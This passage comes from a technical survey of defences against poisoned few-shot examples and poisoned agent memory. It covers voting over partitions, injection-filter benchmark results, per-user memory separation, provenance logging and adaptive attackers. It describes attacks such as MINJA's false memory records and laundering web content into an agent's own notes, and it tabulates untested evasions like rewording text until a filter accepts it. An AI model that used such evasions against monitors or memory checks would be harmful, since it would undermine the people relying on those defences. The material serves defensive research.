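The defence requires nine model calls instead of one. Splitting a 10,000-review pool into nine groups leaves about 1,100 reviews in each, so the nearest examples may be less similar to the query.

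The guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the pool. Resisting an attacker who controls 1% of the shop's pool, or 100 records, would take at least 201 groups of about 50 reviews each, all producing the same answer. Grouping the records by contributor would help, because r would then be the number of contributors. A customer with 50 reviews could change only one vote, although a customer with 50 accounts could still change many. To limit a hostile contractor, the shop would have to group the reviews by who labelled them.

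Voting may also help where the guarantee fails. Dividing the pool randomly into nine groups would spread five near-copies of an expected query over four groups on average, and most of the affected prompts would contain only one planted review among their eight examples. Each would be much less one-sided than a single prompt containing all five planted reviews.

Voting does not stop an attacker who writes the query, because the forged demonstration in a template attack appears in all nine prompts. A backdoored encoder could also affect every group. The method works better for short labels than for an agent's actions or long answers, which rarely match closely enough to count as the same vote.

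### Screening what an agent stores

An agent can check text before saving it to memory. Dash and colleagues used their benchmark of memory attacks to test four filters designed for prompt injection. They divided the attacks into those with recognisable signs in the text, such as a command or suspicious repetition, and those that look like legitimate content. The second group includes false facts, false records of past successes and harmful steps in a skill.

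| Filter | All attacks caught | Recognisable signs | Looks legitimate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, was clearly the best defence. It still missed more than half of the attacks that looked legitimate, which include poisoned demonstrations. Its false alarm rate was low, but if one email in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 6% of its alarms would be genuine.

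Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for legitimate-looking attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks made it slightly worse overall. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false policy can be worded exactly like a real one.

Tests of defences against MINJA, which builds up false records through ordinary queries, gave similar results. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that MINJA's designers found that neither moderation tools such as Llama Guard nor cleaning the memory stopped the attack, because the attacker's requests are plausible and harmless in themselves. For example, a hospital might really move a patient's data to a new number.

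In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), researchers added false statements to an established test of agent memory, and content screening refused none of the 360 poisoned entries. They conclude that the defence has to act when the agent retrieves a memory. Dash and colleagues instead recommend a check when the agent saves one, based on what the agent may store and do and not just on how the text is worded. They did not test this.

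### Separating users and recording sources

Keeping a separate memory for each user stops MINJA without any need to detect attacks, but it leaves each agent with fewer past tasks to learn from. As a middle ground, a company could share only the records that an employee has approved. Separate memories don't help when the victim's own agent processes poisoned content, as in Unit 42's test of a travel assistant.

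Records of where each entry came from, called provenance records, can help against poisoned content of this kind. With them, an agent can read an unknown website without later treating its contents as instructions from the user. However, agents rewrite what they save. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can summarise a web page in its own words, so that the saved note looks like the agent's own conclusion. A later check then finds nothing suspicious in the note and nothing connecting it to the website.

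*MemLineage* (2026) tries to preserve that connection. It digitally signs every entry and stores the signatures in a log designed to reveal tampering. It also builds a graph with weighted links between each entry and the earlier ones the model derived it from. Before a sensitive action, the system checks whether the memories behind it come from an untrusted source.

MemLineage adds less than a millisecond to each frequent operation, so speed isn't an obstacle. However, its tests used scripted attacks and made no calls to a real language model. They can show that the rules work when the graph is right, but not how accurately the system identifies which memories influenced a real model's output.

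*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises MemLineage because it never lets legitimate information from untrusted sources support an action. The paper instead proposes a trusted monitor that records the true origin of each memory entry, which determines what the entry may authorise. The agent cannot change that record by rewriting the entry. Computer-checked proofs support the design, but they apply only to systems that match its assumptions.

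*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) combines two measures. The agent writes its memories with readable notes about their sources, but the system relies on separate records kept by the platform. Before an action, a gate compares its risk with the authority of the memories supporting it. The experiments include versions with only one of the measures, which helps show whether both are needed.

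Such gates suit agents that send money or delete files. They offer less protection to a few-shot classifier, where the harm is a wrong label and there is no unusual action to block. They might also miss MINJA's patient example, because the agent is normally allowed to look up patient records. If all customers are equally trusted, recording which customer supplied an example doesn't show that the example is false.

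A simpler method adds a bonus to the similarity scores of trusted memories so that they rank higher at retrieval. *Utility Under Attack* found no usable size for this bonus at the similarity levels it measured. For example, if the best trusted memory has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and a planted one has 0.90, a bonus of 0.05 leaves the planted memory on top. A bonus of 0.30 corrects this, but it also ranks every trusted memory with a similarity above 0.70 ahead of all untrusted ones, even those that are legitimate and more relevant.

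The same study notes that a low attack success rate can be a misleading measure of a defence, because a memory that no longer retrieves anything useful also produces a low rate. The researchers found that their original experiment had accidentally made "untrusted" almost equivalent to "malicious", which favours any defence that ignores untrusted entries. They added a test in which most untrusted content was harmless, and the defence still worked.

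*When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) notes that dedicated work on memory defences is limited and tends to focus on AgentPoison and MINJA-type attacks. It also claims that no earlier work proposes a defence against poison that arrives through an agent's tools, but MemLineage, which appeared in May, covers documents and tool results.

### Would the defences survive an attacker who knew about them?

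In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues showed that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection can look strong against a fixed set of attacks but fail against attackers who adapt to the defence. A convincing test therefore has to include an attacker who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it.

The tests of few-shot defences described above mostly reused attacks designed for an undefended model, and none adapted its attacks to the defence. For instance, He, Huang and colleagues tested their defences against the strongest settings of each attack, but chose those settings before adding any defence. The right-hand column below lists plausible adaptations that these studies did not test.

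| Defence | Attacks in the test | What an informed attacker could try |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | ICLPoison | Keep only edits that survive paraphrasing |
| Shuffled reasoning | BadChain | Put the false rule into a single step that needs no order |
| ICLShield | ICLAttack and BadChain | Plant examples in the trusted dataset, or poison more of the prompt |
| DARD | Three attacks that alter words in the query | Use a kind of edit missing from the pool |
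| Attacked demonstrations | The three *ICL-Evader* attacks | Disguise the text in a new way |
| Memory filters | MPBench, the benchmark of Dash and colleagues | Reword the text until a copy of the filter accepts it |

Some of these adaptations would be easy. Anyone can download PIGuard or a similar open filter and test texts on it privately. Others, such as getting examples into a dataset that only a few employees can edit, would take more work.

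The voting guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the groups, the model and the selection rule, and chooses exactly where each planted record goes, because r records can change at most r votes. Separate memories similarly don't rely on secrecy, since knowing about them doesn't give one user access to another's. Both defences can fail if their assumptions are wrong, for example if one person controls many accounts or a program writes to the wrong user's memory.
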